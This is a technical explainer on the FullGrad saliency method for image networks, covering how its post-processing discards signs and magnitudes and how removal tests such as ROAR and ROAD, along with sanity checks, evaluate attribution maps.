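A small example is a network with a single filter and a row of four pixels as input. At each position, the filter adds the pixel and its immediate neighbours, then subtracts 2. Positions beyond the ends of the row count as zero. The output f is the sum of the four neurons' values after their ReLUs. For the input (1, 2, 1, 0), the values before the ReLUs are 1, 2, 1 and −1. The last neuron is off, so the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

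| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input×Gradient | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Bias-gradients | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The input-gradient at position 2 is 3 because that pixel feeds three neurons that are on. The bias-gradients line up with the pixels, so we can add the two rows position by position, and the result still sums to the output.

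Srinivas and Fleuret also want the hidden layers in the saliency map because they can capture the importance of groups of pixels. A person can recognise a bicycle in a photograph with any one pixel missing, but not so easily with a whole wheel missing, so the wheel's importance is not the sum of its pixels' importances. A neuron that takes input from a patch of the image can capture the importance of the patch as a whole, and neurons in deeper layers take input from larger patches.

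Deeper layers usually have smaller grids. In VGG-16, the grids shrink from 224 × 224 cells in the first layers to 14 × 14 in the last convolutional ones. FullGrad enlarges them all to the size of the image. A neuron in the last convolutional layer takes input from a patch of 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph, but after enlargement its score mainly covers about 16 × 16 pixels in the middle of that patch. A conference reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper worried that this would make the explanation less precise.

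Fully connected layers can't be drawn this way, because each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer and so its bias has no position in the image. VGG-16 has three such layers, which contain 9,192 of its 13,416 bias parameters. Vision transformers apply most of their linear layers to each image patch separately, so the bias-gradients of those layers do have positions.

### The FullGrad formula

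The FullGrad map of an input x is

S(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σ_layers Σ_channels ψ(bias-gradients of the channel)

Here ⊙ means multiplying position by position, a channel is the grid belonging to one filter, and ψ is the post-processing. Srinivas and Fleuret call ψ "a normalization function" on their poster, but the version they use also removes the signs. Each of the procedure's five steps discards some information.

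1. Multiply the input-gradient by the input. A pixel with the value zero then gets a score of zero in this term, however sensitive the output is to it.
2. Take absolute values. Contributions that raise the output now look the same as contributions that lower it.
3. Rescale each grid to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range. This removes the grid's overall size. Both (5, 5, 5, 6) and (0, 0, 0, 0.01) become (0, 0, 0, 1), and a grid with the same value everywhere goes blank, however large that value is.
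4. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Enlarging (0, 1) to four positions gives (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1). The smooth transition comes from the interpolation, not from the network.
5. Add the grids over all channels and layers. The viewer can no longer tell which filter or layer a bright spot came from.

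In the one-filter network, Input×Gradient becomes (0.33, 1, 0.33, 0) and the bias-gradients become (1, 1, 1, 0). The FullGrad map is their sum, (1.33, 2, 1.33, 0).

Srinivas and Fleuret chose this procedure because it gave the sharpest maps in their experiments. They attribute this to the rescaling, which lets each neuron's map "vote independently" on which positions are important. Without it, a few channels with very large bias-gradients could outweigh hundreds of others. But rescaling also gives a channel with almost no effect on the output the same weight as one that determines it.

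In a visual comparison, input-gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad mostly highlighted the edges of objects, while Grad-CAM highlighted broad regions without clear boundaries. FullGrad maps filled in the objects and stayed mostly within their outlines.

### What happens to the biases

A filter has the same bias at every position, so its grid of bias-gradients is a grid of derivatives multiplied by one constant. Taking absolute values removes the constant's sign, and rescaling removes its size. So although FullGrad was designed to take account of biases, the value of a nonzero bias affects the map only indirectly, by helping to determine which neurons are on.

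Changing the bias in the one-filter network from −2 to −2.5 shows this. The same three neurons stay on, and the output falls from 4 to 2.5. The bias-gradients change from (−2, −2, −2, 0) to (−2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 0), but both become (1, 1, 1, 0) after post-processing, so the FullGrad map stays the same. The full-gradients detect this change and the picture made from them doesn't. (If software rescales all the channels of a layer together, the biases still influence how much each channel counts relative to the others in that layer.)

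The map can depend more on how an engineer stores the constants than on their values. In the batch normalisation example from an earlier section, a neuron's own bias contributed 1.5 and the normalisation contributed −1.5. If a filter has these two constants at every position, each produces a grid, and the two grids are identical after rescaling, so the channel counts twice. Merging the normalisation into the convolution doesn't change the network's function, but it leaves a bias of zero, so the channel disappears from the map.

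The number of channels also affects how much each layer counts. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, and 3,072 of them are in the six deepest layers, where the grids are only 28 × 28 or 14 × 14. Nearly three quarters of the grids in the sum are therefore coarse, and the input term is a tiny share of the total. keras_explainable, a Keras implementation, averages over the channels of each layer instead of adding them. For VGG-16's convolutional layers, this would give the input term the same weight as each of the 13 layers, or a fourteenth of the total. Two programs can therefore produce different "FullGrad" maps for the same network and photograph.

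Neither version includes the output layer's bias. The usage guide, keras_explainable's *Full Gradients*, tells users to exclude that layer when they collect the biases. Changing the output layer's bias for the "dog" score therefore changes the full-gradients, but not the FullGrad map or the input-gradient.

### Three pictures of the same grids

The choice of ψ can change which positions stand out. Suppose three channels have the following bias-gradients over four positions.

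| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **Signed sum** | 0.01 | −1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| **Absolute values, rescaled and added** | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| **Positive parts, added** | 3.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The signed sum highlights positions 2 and 3. It shows the biases' net contribution at each position, and its total of 0.03 is exactly what these three channels' biases contribute to the output. A viewer might wrongly infer that little happens at position 1, where two large contributions cancel.

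The default FullGrad processing highlights positions 1 and 4. It turns channel A's (3, −1, 0, 0) into (1, 0.33, 0, 0) and channel C's (0.01, 0, 0, 0.02) into (0.5, 0, 0, 1). The result shows where each channel's bias-gradients are largest relative to the rest of its grid. A viewer might wrongly infer that position 4 matters three times as much as position 2, when position 4's contribution is one-fiftieth the size.

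The positive parts highlight positions 1 and 3, where biases raise the output before any negative contributions are subtracted. Channel B almost cancels channel A at position 1, so the highlight there does not mean that position 1 strongly favours the output overall.

Another reviewer asked Srinivas and Fleuret to confirm that they had added signed maps, which the reviewer thought "would make most sense". The published formula instead takes absolute values before adding. Taking them after adding would give (0.01, 1, 1, 0.02), making position 1 the least important instead of the most.

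### What the map cannot recover

The default map is the same for f and −f. Reversing the signs of the output layer's weights and bias turns f into −f and changes the sign of every full-gradient, but taking absolute values removes the difference. The map is also the same for f and 5f, because multiplying the same weights and bias by 5 multiplies every full-gradient by 5, and rescaling divides the 5 out.

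In the one-filter network, the same input therefore gives the map (1.33, 2, 1.33, 0) whether the output is 4, −4 or 20. No fixed rule could recover all three outputs from that map and input, so the FullGrad map is not complete even in Srinivas and Fleuret's loose sense.

This causes a problem when the output is the difference between two class scores, which a user may have picked because single scores are ambiguous. Switching from "dog" minus "cat" to "cat" minus "dog" flips the sign of the output but leaves the default FullGrad map unchanged, so the map can't show which parts of the photograph favour the dog and which favour the cat.

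Sarpong and Commey say that FullGrad satisfies completeness, but their formula doesn't describe the default FullGrad map because it leaves out the absolute values and rescaling. It adds a bias contribution from each layer to the Input×Gradient score of every feature. If that contribution is the layer's total, the formula counts it once per feature. In the small network from the earlier sections at (2, 0.9), the scores would be 6 − 2 = 4 and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which sum to 2.9 instead of 4.9. If the contribution is only the part at that feature's position, the formula gives a signed map.

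The default map also lacks weak dependence, because its first term multiplies the gradient by the input. The inputs (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1.5, 0) turn on the same three neurons of the one-filter network, so they lie in the same linear region. The output is 4 for both. But Input×Gradient is (4, 3, 3, 0) for the second input, and the FullGrad map changes from (1.33, 2, 1.33, 0) for the first to (2, 1.75, 1.75, 0) for the second. The most important position moves from 2 to 1, although the output responds to small changes in the same way at both inputs.

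Leaving out the multiplication by the input fixes this. The map then uses the rescaled gradient, (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and equals (1.5, 2, 1.5, 0) for both inputs. It is constant throughout the region, like the full-gradients, but it still doesn't determine the output.

For the scores to sum to the output, the user has to keep the multiplication by the input and drop the absolute values and rescaling. Enlarging a 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 turns each cell into about 256 pixels, so the software also has to divide by that number to avoid counting each contribution about 256 times. The sum must also include the biases of the fully connected layers. The user could spread them evenly over the image, which gives no information about location, or print their total beside it.

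Srinivas and Fleuret state that summing over all positions without ψ gives the exact output. For networks with fully connected layers, this is true only if the sum also includes those layers' biases.

| Change to the default map | Constant within a linear region | Scores sum to the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Leave out the multiplication by the input | Yes | No |
| Keep signs and sizes, correct the enlargement and include all biases | No | Yes |
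| Make both changes | Yes | No |

For both inputs, making both changes in the one-filter network gives (2, 3, 2, 1) + (−2, −2, −2, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1), which sums to 2, not 4.

### Other ways to draw the full-gradients

The full-gradients can produce many other pictures, which suit different questions.

| Picture | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Default FullGrad map | Where do many channels have their relatively largest contributions, in either direction? |
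| Signed map | What is the net contribution placed at each position? |
| Separate positive and negative maps | Where do contributions raise the output, and where do they lower it? |
| Absolute values without rescaling | Where are contributions large, in either direction? |
| One map per layer | At which depth and scale do the contributions arise? |
| One map per neuron (channel) | Where does the output respond to this particular filter? |
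| No multiplication by the input | Where is the output relatively sensitive to small changes in pixels or filter responses? |
| Simple FullGrad | Which positions stand out if we ignore the biases? |
| Smooth FullGrad | Which positions stand out on average when we add a little noise to the image? |

The signs of bias-gradients are easy to misread, so signed maps can mislead, even though they seem the natural choice for finding evidence for and against a class. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper gave the example y = 10 − relu(b − x). With b = 3 and x = 1, the output is 8. The input contributes 1, the bias b contributes −3 and the constant contributes 10. If the map places the contribution of b at the position of x, that position gets 1 − 3 = −2. A viewer would conclude that x lowers the output, but raising x from 1 to 2 raises the output from 8 to 9.

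The one-filter network has the same problem. Every neuron that is on raises the output, but its bias-gradient is negative because the filter has a negative bias, which acts as a threshold. The signed map is (0, 4, 0, 0). The pixels at positions 1 and 3 get zero, even though raising either of them by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2.

Drawing the positive and negative parts in separate maps keeps them from cancelling. In the three-channel example, the positive map is (3.01, 0, 1, 0.02) and the negative map is (3, 1, 0, 0), so position 1 is prominent in both. Separate maps are probably the most informative way to show a conflict between channels.

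But the two maps need a common scale. The plotting code in Olympus, a machine-learning toolkit, instead divides positive gradients by the largest positive value and negative ones by the most negative value. A gradient of (10, −0.1) would produce a positive map of (1, 0) and a negative map of (0, 1), as if the two effects were equally strong.

**Taking absolute values without rescaling** keeps the sizes but drops the signs, so the three-channel example becomes (6.01, 1, 1, 0.02). Position 1 is still the most prominent, but position 4 almost disappears. Srinivas and Fleuret used this version for some experiments on handwritten digits. The map is the same for f and −f, but five times as large for 5f.

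**Maps of single layers and neurons.** In Srinivas and Fleuret's maps of VGG-16, the combined map marked out the object well, but no single hidden layer's bias-gradients did. They interpret the layers as showing a pixel's importance in contexts of different sizes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) note in *CAMERAS* that early layers have high resolution but respond little to the choice of class, while deeper layers respond to the class but have low resolution. A sharp outline in the combined map may therefore come mainly from layers that would outline the object whatever class the user chose, which the user can check by looking at each layer's map separately.

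Making one map per filter gives 4,224 maps for VGG-16, so the user needs some way to select a few. Each map shows where the output is sensitive to one filter's response, but not what the filter detects. A negative bias reverses the map's signs.

**Simple and Smooth FullGrad.** Idiap's reference code includes two variants of the default map. Simple FullGrad leaves out the biases and adds up the gradients of each layer. If the software rescales every channel separately, this makes little difference, because rescaling removes the size of each bias. Simple FullGrad then differs from the default map only where a bias is zero or a channel has more than one constant. If the software rescales whole layers, the difference can be larger, because only the default map gives more weight to channels with large biases.

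Smooth FullGrad keeps the biases but averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Like SmoothGrad, it isn't constant within a linear region. According to Idiap, neither variant satisfies completeness or exactly decomposes the output.

With noisy copies, it also matters whether the software drops the signs before or after averaging. Take the function |x| at x = 0, where the slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The signed slopes average to 0, and the absolute slopes average to 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the function, which here is flat at x = 0. The average of the absolute slopes shows that the function is steep nearby, but not how the smoothed function would respond to a change.

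FullGrad+, a variant that Mehri and colleagues tested on vision transformers, comes from *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024). Its formula has no absolute values or rescaling, so opposite contributions can cancel and large ones count for more. The paper introduced two ways of combining maps across layers while coping with noisy ones. One of them, also called SkipPLUS, leaves out the first few layers. This hides what those layers contribute but could help with the problem that Jalwana and colleagues describe.

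*TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting red palm mites on plants, uses the name FullGrad for a different procedure, which adds the signed terms before normalising the result. If the normalisation rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1, the three-channel example becomes (0.505, 0, 1, 0.51). Position 2, which lowers the output more than any other, scores 0, while positions 1 and 4, which contribute almost nothing, score about 0.5. A reader used to the default FullGrad map, where a score of 0 means a small contribution, would misread this picture.

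The same thing can happen when software turns finished scores into colours. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the attribution library Zennit, describes a default that stretches the colour range from the smallest score to the largest. For scores of −1, 0 and 3, zero falls a quarter of the way along the range instead of at the neutral colour in the middle. Users can avoid this by setting the limits to −3 and 3. Stretching also makes weak maps look as vivid as strong ones, so comparing the maps of two photographs requires the same limits for both.

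Each pixel in a colour photograph has three scores, so we also have to choose how to combine them. If the scores are 2, −2 and 0.1, adding them gives 0.1, but adding their absolute values gives 4.1.

### Choosing the post-processing

Srinivas and Fleuret call the FullGrad map approximate and write that it "merely attempts to capture information from multiple maps" in one coherent image. The reviewer who raised the problem of signs helped shape their discussion of post-processing, and they thank the reviewer for it. The reviewer had feared a repeat of what happened with guided backpropagation, whose popularity had done harm in some areas of biology and medicine because it tends to highlight irrelevant features.

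They advise readers to "choose the post-processing function based on the evaluation metrics that are most relevant". They think the default is probably sufficient for most computer vision applications, and in other fields they recommend asking experts which metrics are suitable. In their experiments, removing the absolute values improved results on a task that depends on signs but worsened them on pixel-removal tests.

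This advice is useful when a metric closely matches what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to find unimportant parts of an image can reasonably choose whichever map finds them best. But an unsigned map, such as the default one, is unsuitable for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan count against a diagnosis. However well it scores on such a test, it would look the same if all the evidence had the opposite sign.

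## Testing a map by removing pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the post-processing by metric, which requires a way to measure how good a map is. Nobody has a correct map to compare it with, so researchers test maps indirectly. They alter the pixels that a map ranks highest or lowest and measure how much the network's output changes. Altering important pixels should change it a lot, and altering unimportant ones should change it little.

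Adding up a map's scores cannot replace testing it by removing pixels. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method with additive completeness passes the adding-up check trivially. They also note that researchers measure a map's faithfulness (how well it reflects what the network does) in several ways that are not equivalent.

### Deleting the most salient pixels

The simplest test has four steps:

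1. Rank the pixels of an image by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fixed colour, such as black or the average colour.
3. Run the same network on the damaged image and record its output for the original class.
4. Repeat with more pixels, and average the results over many images.

The faster the output falls as salient pixels are removed, the better the map. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed a version that alters whole regions, starting with the most salient. Many later papers plot the output against the number of pixels removed and report the area under the curve as a "deletion" score. The companion "insertion" score is computed by restoring pixels to a blurred image, most salient first, so a faster rise in the output is better.

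Deletion favours maps that highlight pixels necessary for the prediction. But the network wasn't trained on photographs with blacked-out patches, and the sharp edges around the patches can also change its output. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried this test on VGG-16, they found that for several methods, deleting the highest-ranked pixels changed the output about as much as deleting random ones.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

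The replacement colour also matters. The one-filter network from the previous section outputs 4 for the pixels (1, 2, 1, 0). We can delete a pixel by setting it to 0 or to 1, the average of the row.

| Deleted pixel | Output if set to 0 | Output if set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Position 4 | 4 | 5 |

Position 2 matters most either way. With zeros, position 4 has no effect, while with averages it has more effect than positions 1 and 3. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment on real networks in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value.

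### Deleting the least salient pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret responded to the problem of artefacts by reversing the order. They replaced the least salient pixels with black ones and measured

|f(x′) − f(x)| / |f(x)|

where x′ is the damaged image and f is the output for the most confident class. A good map should leave the output nearly unchanged. They ran this test on the ImageNet validation images, using a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. FullGrad changed the output least, ahead of Grad-CAM, input-gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

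This test favours maps that identify the unimportant parts of an image. It doesn't measure how a map ranks the remaining pixels, so a map can score well without identifying the most important ones. Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that the reversal "partially decouples" artefacts from the loss of salient pixels, since blackening the background still produces an unusual photograph.

The replacement colour can change which map scores better. In the one-filter network, the default FullGrad map is (1.33, 2, 1.33, 0), so the test deletes position 4 first. The signed map is (0, 4, 0, 0), so positions 1, 3 and 4 tie for last place and the test deletes one of them at random. If the replacement value is 0, the deletion changes the output by 0% for the FullGrad map and by 33% on average for the signed map. If the replacement value is 1, the changes are 25% and 8%, and the signed map scores better.

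The formula also tends to penalise signed maps. A pixel that counts strongly against the class has a large negative score, so a ranking by signed score puts it last and the test deletes it early. The output then rises, and the formula counts any change, up or down, as an error. Dropping the signs moves the pixel up the ranking and improves the result, even when the user wants the signs to show which pixels count against the class.

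### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate the loss of information from the effect of artefacts. Their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), lets a new network get used to the damage:

1. Compute a map for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
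4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

Lower accuracy is better because it suggests the map found the pixels that distinguish the classes. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and made 540 modified datasets in total.

Input-gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did worse than random deletion. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad did no better than random deletion, but squaring each noisy gradient before averaging made it far better.

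Srinivas and Fleuret ran ROAR on CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer VGG network and averaged three runs. FullGrad lowered accuracy most, ahead of Grad-CAM, input-gradients, integrated gradients and squared SmoothGrad. That was a strong result in 2019, since squared SmoothGrad was among the best methods on this test.

ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network is different from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises buses only by their wheels, and a map correctly highlights the wheels. After ROAR deletes them, a new network can learn to recognise buses by their windows. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

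Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the original and retrained networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. An experiment by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, weakens this argument. They ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random deletion. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when they deleted half of each image as scattered pixels, and 28% when they deleted half as one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a better result, so the rectangle scores much better even though it contains no information about the original network.

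Hooker and colleagues also use an artificial dataset to defend retraining. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. When the other 12 are deleted first, a linear model quickly gets worse unless it is retrained, which they count as a failure of the older test. But all 16 features contain the same random noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel the noise in the four. (If one feature is signal plus noise and another is noise alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal.) So the 12 features matter to the original model, although a retrained model can do without them. Because ROAR retrains the model, it measures what information remains in the data rather than what the existing model uses, which is what testing without retraining measures.

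### Clues left in the damaged images

Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out, and the new network can use the position of the blank area to answer.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the choice of pixels to remove can itself reveal the class of an ordinary photograph. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record which pixels a map would delete but not their values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

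They also compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most salient pixels were deleted first and when the least salient were deleted first. When they filled deleted pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the network, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last among four related methods with one deletion order and first with the other.

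Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. With ROAD, the correlation between the two deletion orders rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The rankings with and without retraining were also similar, so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

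Negative scores can leave another kind of clue. Suppose fur is evidence for both "dog" and "cat", but stronger evidence for "cat". In photographs of dogs, fur may then get a negative score for "dog", so ROAR leaves it in the image. In photographs of cats, it gets a positive score for "cat", and ROAR deletes it. Fur now appears only in the dog photographs, so a new network can use it to identify dogs. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this helps to explain why so many methods did worse than random on ROAR.

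Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores avoids this problem. In an example that used integrated gradients and deleted 90% of the pixels, this change brought the retrained accuracy to 6% below that of random deletion. This result is consistent with Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores made the basic methods slightly better than random. The default FullGrad map has no negative scores, so it has an advantage on ROAR over any map that keeps its signs.

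### Turning an 8 into a 3

Some tests require signs. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced digit flipping for MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3:

1. Compute each pixel's score for "8" and its score for "3".
2. Subtract the second from the first.
3. Erase the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image.
4. Measure how much the log-odds of "3" against "8" increase.

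The log-odds are the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. With softmax, they equal the difference between the two class scores.

A map does well if it finds pixels that favour one class over the other. Suppose a pixel contributes 2 to the score for "8" and −2 to the score for "3". The signed difference is 4, so the pixel is a good one to erase. If the map drops the signs, both contributions become 2 and the difference is 0, so the pixel stays.

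Digit flipping works well for a digit like 8, which looks like a 3 with extra strokes on the left. It can't test whether a map correctly marks blank space as important, because erasing a blank pixel changes nothing. Success on white strokes against a black background is also weak evidence about photographs, where erasing an object doesn't leave a natural background behind.

### The same full-gradients with and without signs

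Srinivas and Fleuret used MNIST to compare two ways of making a saliency map from the same full-gradients. Both methods enlarge the grids and add them up without rescaling, but one keeps the signs and the other takes absolute values first. The table gives the results for digit flipping, where higher is better, and for deleting the least salient pixels, where lower is better.

| Method | Digit flipping | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
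|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |
| Input-gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0 ± 0 | 0.004 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad, unsigned | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.06 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| FullGrad, signed | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |

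At digit flipping, the signed version is the best of the five, and the unsigned version is worse than the plain input-gradient. When the least salient pixels are deleted, integrated gradients does better than both versions, and the unsigned version does better than the signed one at every level.

These gaps are weak evidence by themselves. Srinivas and Fleuret don't define the ± values or give the number of images. If the values are standard deviations across images, the gap of 4.67 between the two versions at digit flipping is small compared with the spreads of 18 and 21. If the two sets of results are also treated as independent, that gap would need about 145 images to reach two standard errors. The gap of 1.01 between signed FullGrad and the input-gradient would need about 2,600, and the MNIST test set has only 974 eights. Comparing the methods image by image could show whether they differ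 using fewer images, but that requires the spread of the differences, which the paper doesn't report.

With 90% of the pixels deleted, the two versions of FullGrad differ by only 0.08, which is less than the spreads of 0.27 and 0.30. The evidence is clearer at 70%, where the scores are 0.08 and 0.34.

Integrated gradients probably did well on MNIST because about four fifths of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, the method gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and replacing a black pixel with black has no effect. If the test deletes the pixels with scores closest to zero first, it can therefore delete most of the image without touching the digit. When it deletes 90% of the pixels, it has to delete about half of the digit as well, and the error jumps to 0.44. Srinivas and Fleuret also suspect that black-and-white images suit integrated gradients. On ImageNet, where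 few pixels are black, FullGrad did better.

The best method depends on both the metric and the dataset, because the tests measure different things. Digit flipping measures whether a map separates the evidence for two classes, while deleting the least salient pixels measures whether it identifies pixels that don't affect one output.

### Choosing the picture by its test score

Srinivas and Fleuret's advice to choose the post-processing by metric follows from these results. They did so themselves, keeping the rescaling for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but dropping it for MNIST, where the deletion test worked much better without it. A user who follows this advice risks tuning the map to the test and mistaking the higher score for a better description of the network.

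Song and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They blurred finished maps, or replaced each score with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

They also prove that changing a map can improve its score while removing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two random pixels, and the label is the value of the first. The original map highlights the first or the second pixel, depending on the network. Replacing it with a map that always highlights the first pixel removes this dependence on the network but improves the ROAR score, because deleting that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

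FullGrad's maps are smooth because it enlarges the coarse grids from deep layers. Some of its lead over input-gradients and integrated gradients in 2019 may come from that smoothness. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, since FullGrad also beat Grad-CAM, whose maps are usually even smoother.

Other researchers optimise the test score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the ranking of pixels for the insertion and deletion curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but then examines the hidden layers, because the network may reach the same output from a partly blanked image through a different internal computation. Srinivas and Fleuret had already argued that if an unambiguous metric existed, it would be better to optimise it directly than to use saliency maps.

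Their advice works best when users first make the main choices, such as whether to keep the signs, based on the question they want to answer. A test can then help with smaller choices, such as how to combine layers. Tuning on one set of images and testing on another guards against settings that do well by chance, but not against a test that gives blurrier maps better scores. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its ROAR score. Blurring all the competing maps by the same amount would be another useful check.

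### Removal tests in 2025 and 2026

Removal tests are still the usual way to compare attribution methods, but researchers now often run several versions. *MambaLIFT* (2026) ranks pixels by the size of their scores and deletes them in two orders, largest first and smallest first. It fixes each method's settings before testing on 1,000 new images, then repeats the test, replacing the deleted pixels with blurred ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least salient pixels first and also runs the ROAD test in both orders. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD because the shape of the deleted area can leak information in the standard tests.

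*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists three choices that affect the results of a deletion test: how large the deleted patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the predicted class or the true one. The number of pixels deleted at each step also matters. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area. An ordinary deletion test removes all of that evidence in its first step, so it can't show whether the map ranked it first. The paper therefore spaces the steps logarithmically.

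The ranking of methods still depends on whether the maps keep the signs of pixel contributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares signed and unsigned versions of one method. The unsigned version does better on insertion and deletion, and the signed version is better at locating the object. According to the paper, background pixels push the output in different directions along the path from the baseline, so their signed contributions cancel. This keeps the map on the object but hides pixels that the network responds to.

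Cai and colleagues propose replacing ROAR with a test that keeps the most salient pixels, deletes the rest and retrains only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. On small datasets, integrated gradients beats SmoothGrad and the plain gradient in this test. Cai and colleagues expected that result from theory and cite it as support for the test, which is partly circular because the test is meant to check such expectations. On a vision transformer, integrated gradients did barely better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the most salient pixels, with full retraining, and found that it barely separated the methods.

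No method consistently scores best. *FRInGe* (2026) compares a new method with ten others on six architectures and finds that the methods have different strengths, with none best overall. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that even ROAD gives inconsistent results across models, datasets and training epochs. FullGrad's lead over four methods on two datasets in 2019 is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on another network. The transformer results of Mehri and colleagues don't establish its ranking either, because their best scores are for FullGrad+, which uses a different formula.

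One way around these problems is to build a network for which part of the correct answer is known. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use backdoors, which are patterns planted during training to make the network predict a chosen class. A good map should highlight the pattern when it appears. Yang and colleagues also hold the post-processing and the choice of output constant when they rank the methods, because they think both can distort the comparison. But a planted pattern is usually much simpler than the cues a network learns from ordinary photographs, so a map that finds the pattern may still miss those cues.

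## Testing whether a map depends on the class and the weights

A map that always highlights the same pixel can score well on a removal test even though it doesn't depend on the network. Two further checks test for this dependence directly. One compares the maps for two classes on the same photograph. The other replaces the trained weights with random numbers and measures how much the map changes.

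### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on a network's weights. They randomised Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, one block of layers at a time from the output down to the first layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest trained. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what makes a digit a 3, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

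The input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the weights in every layer were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

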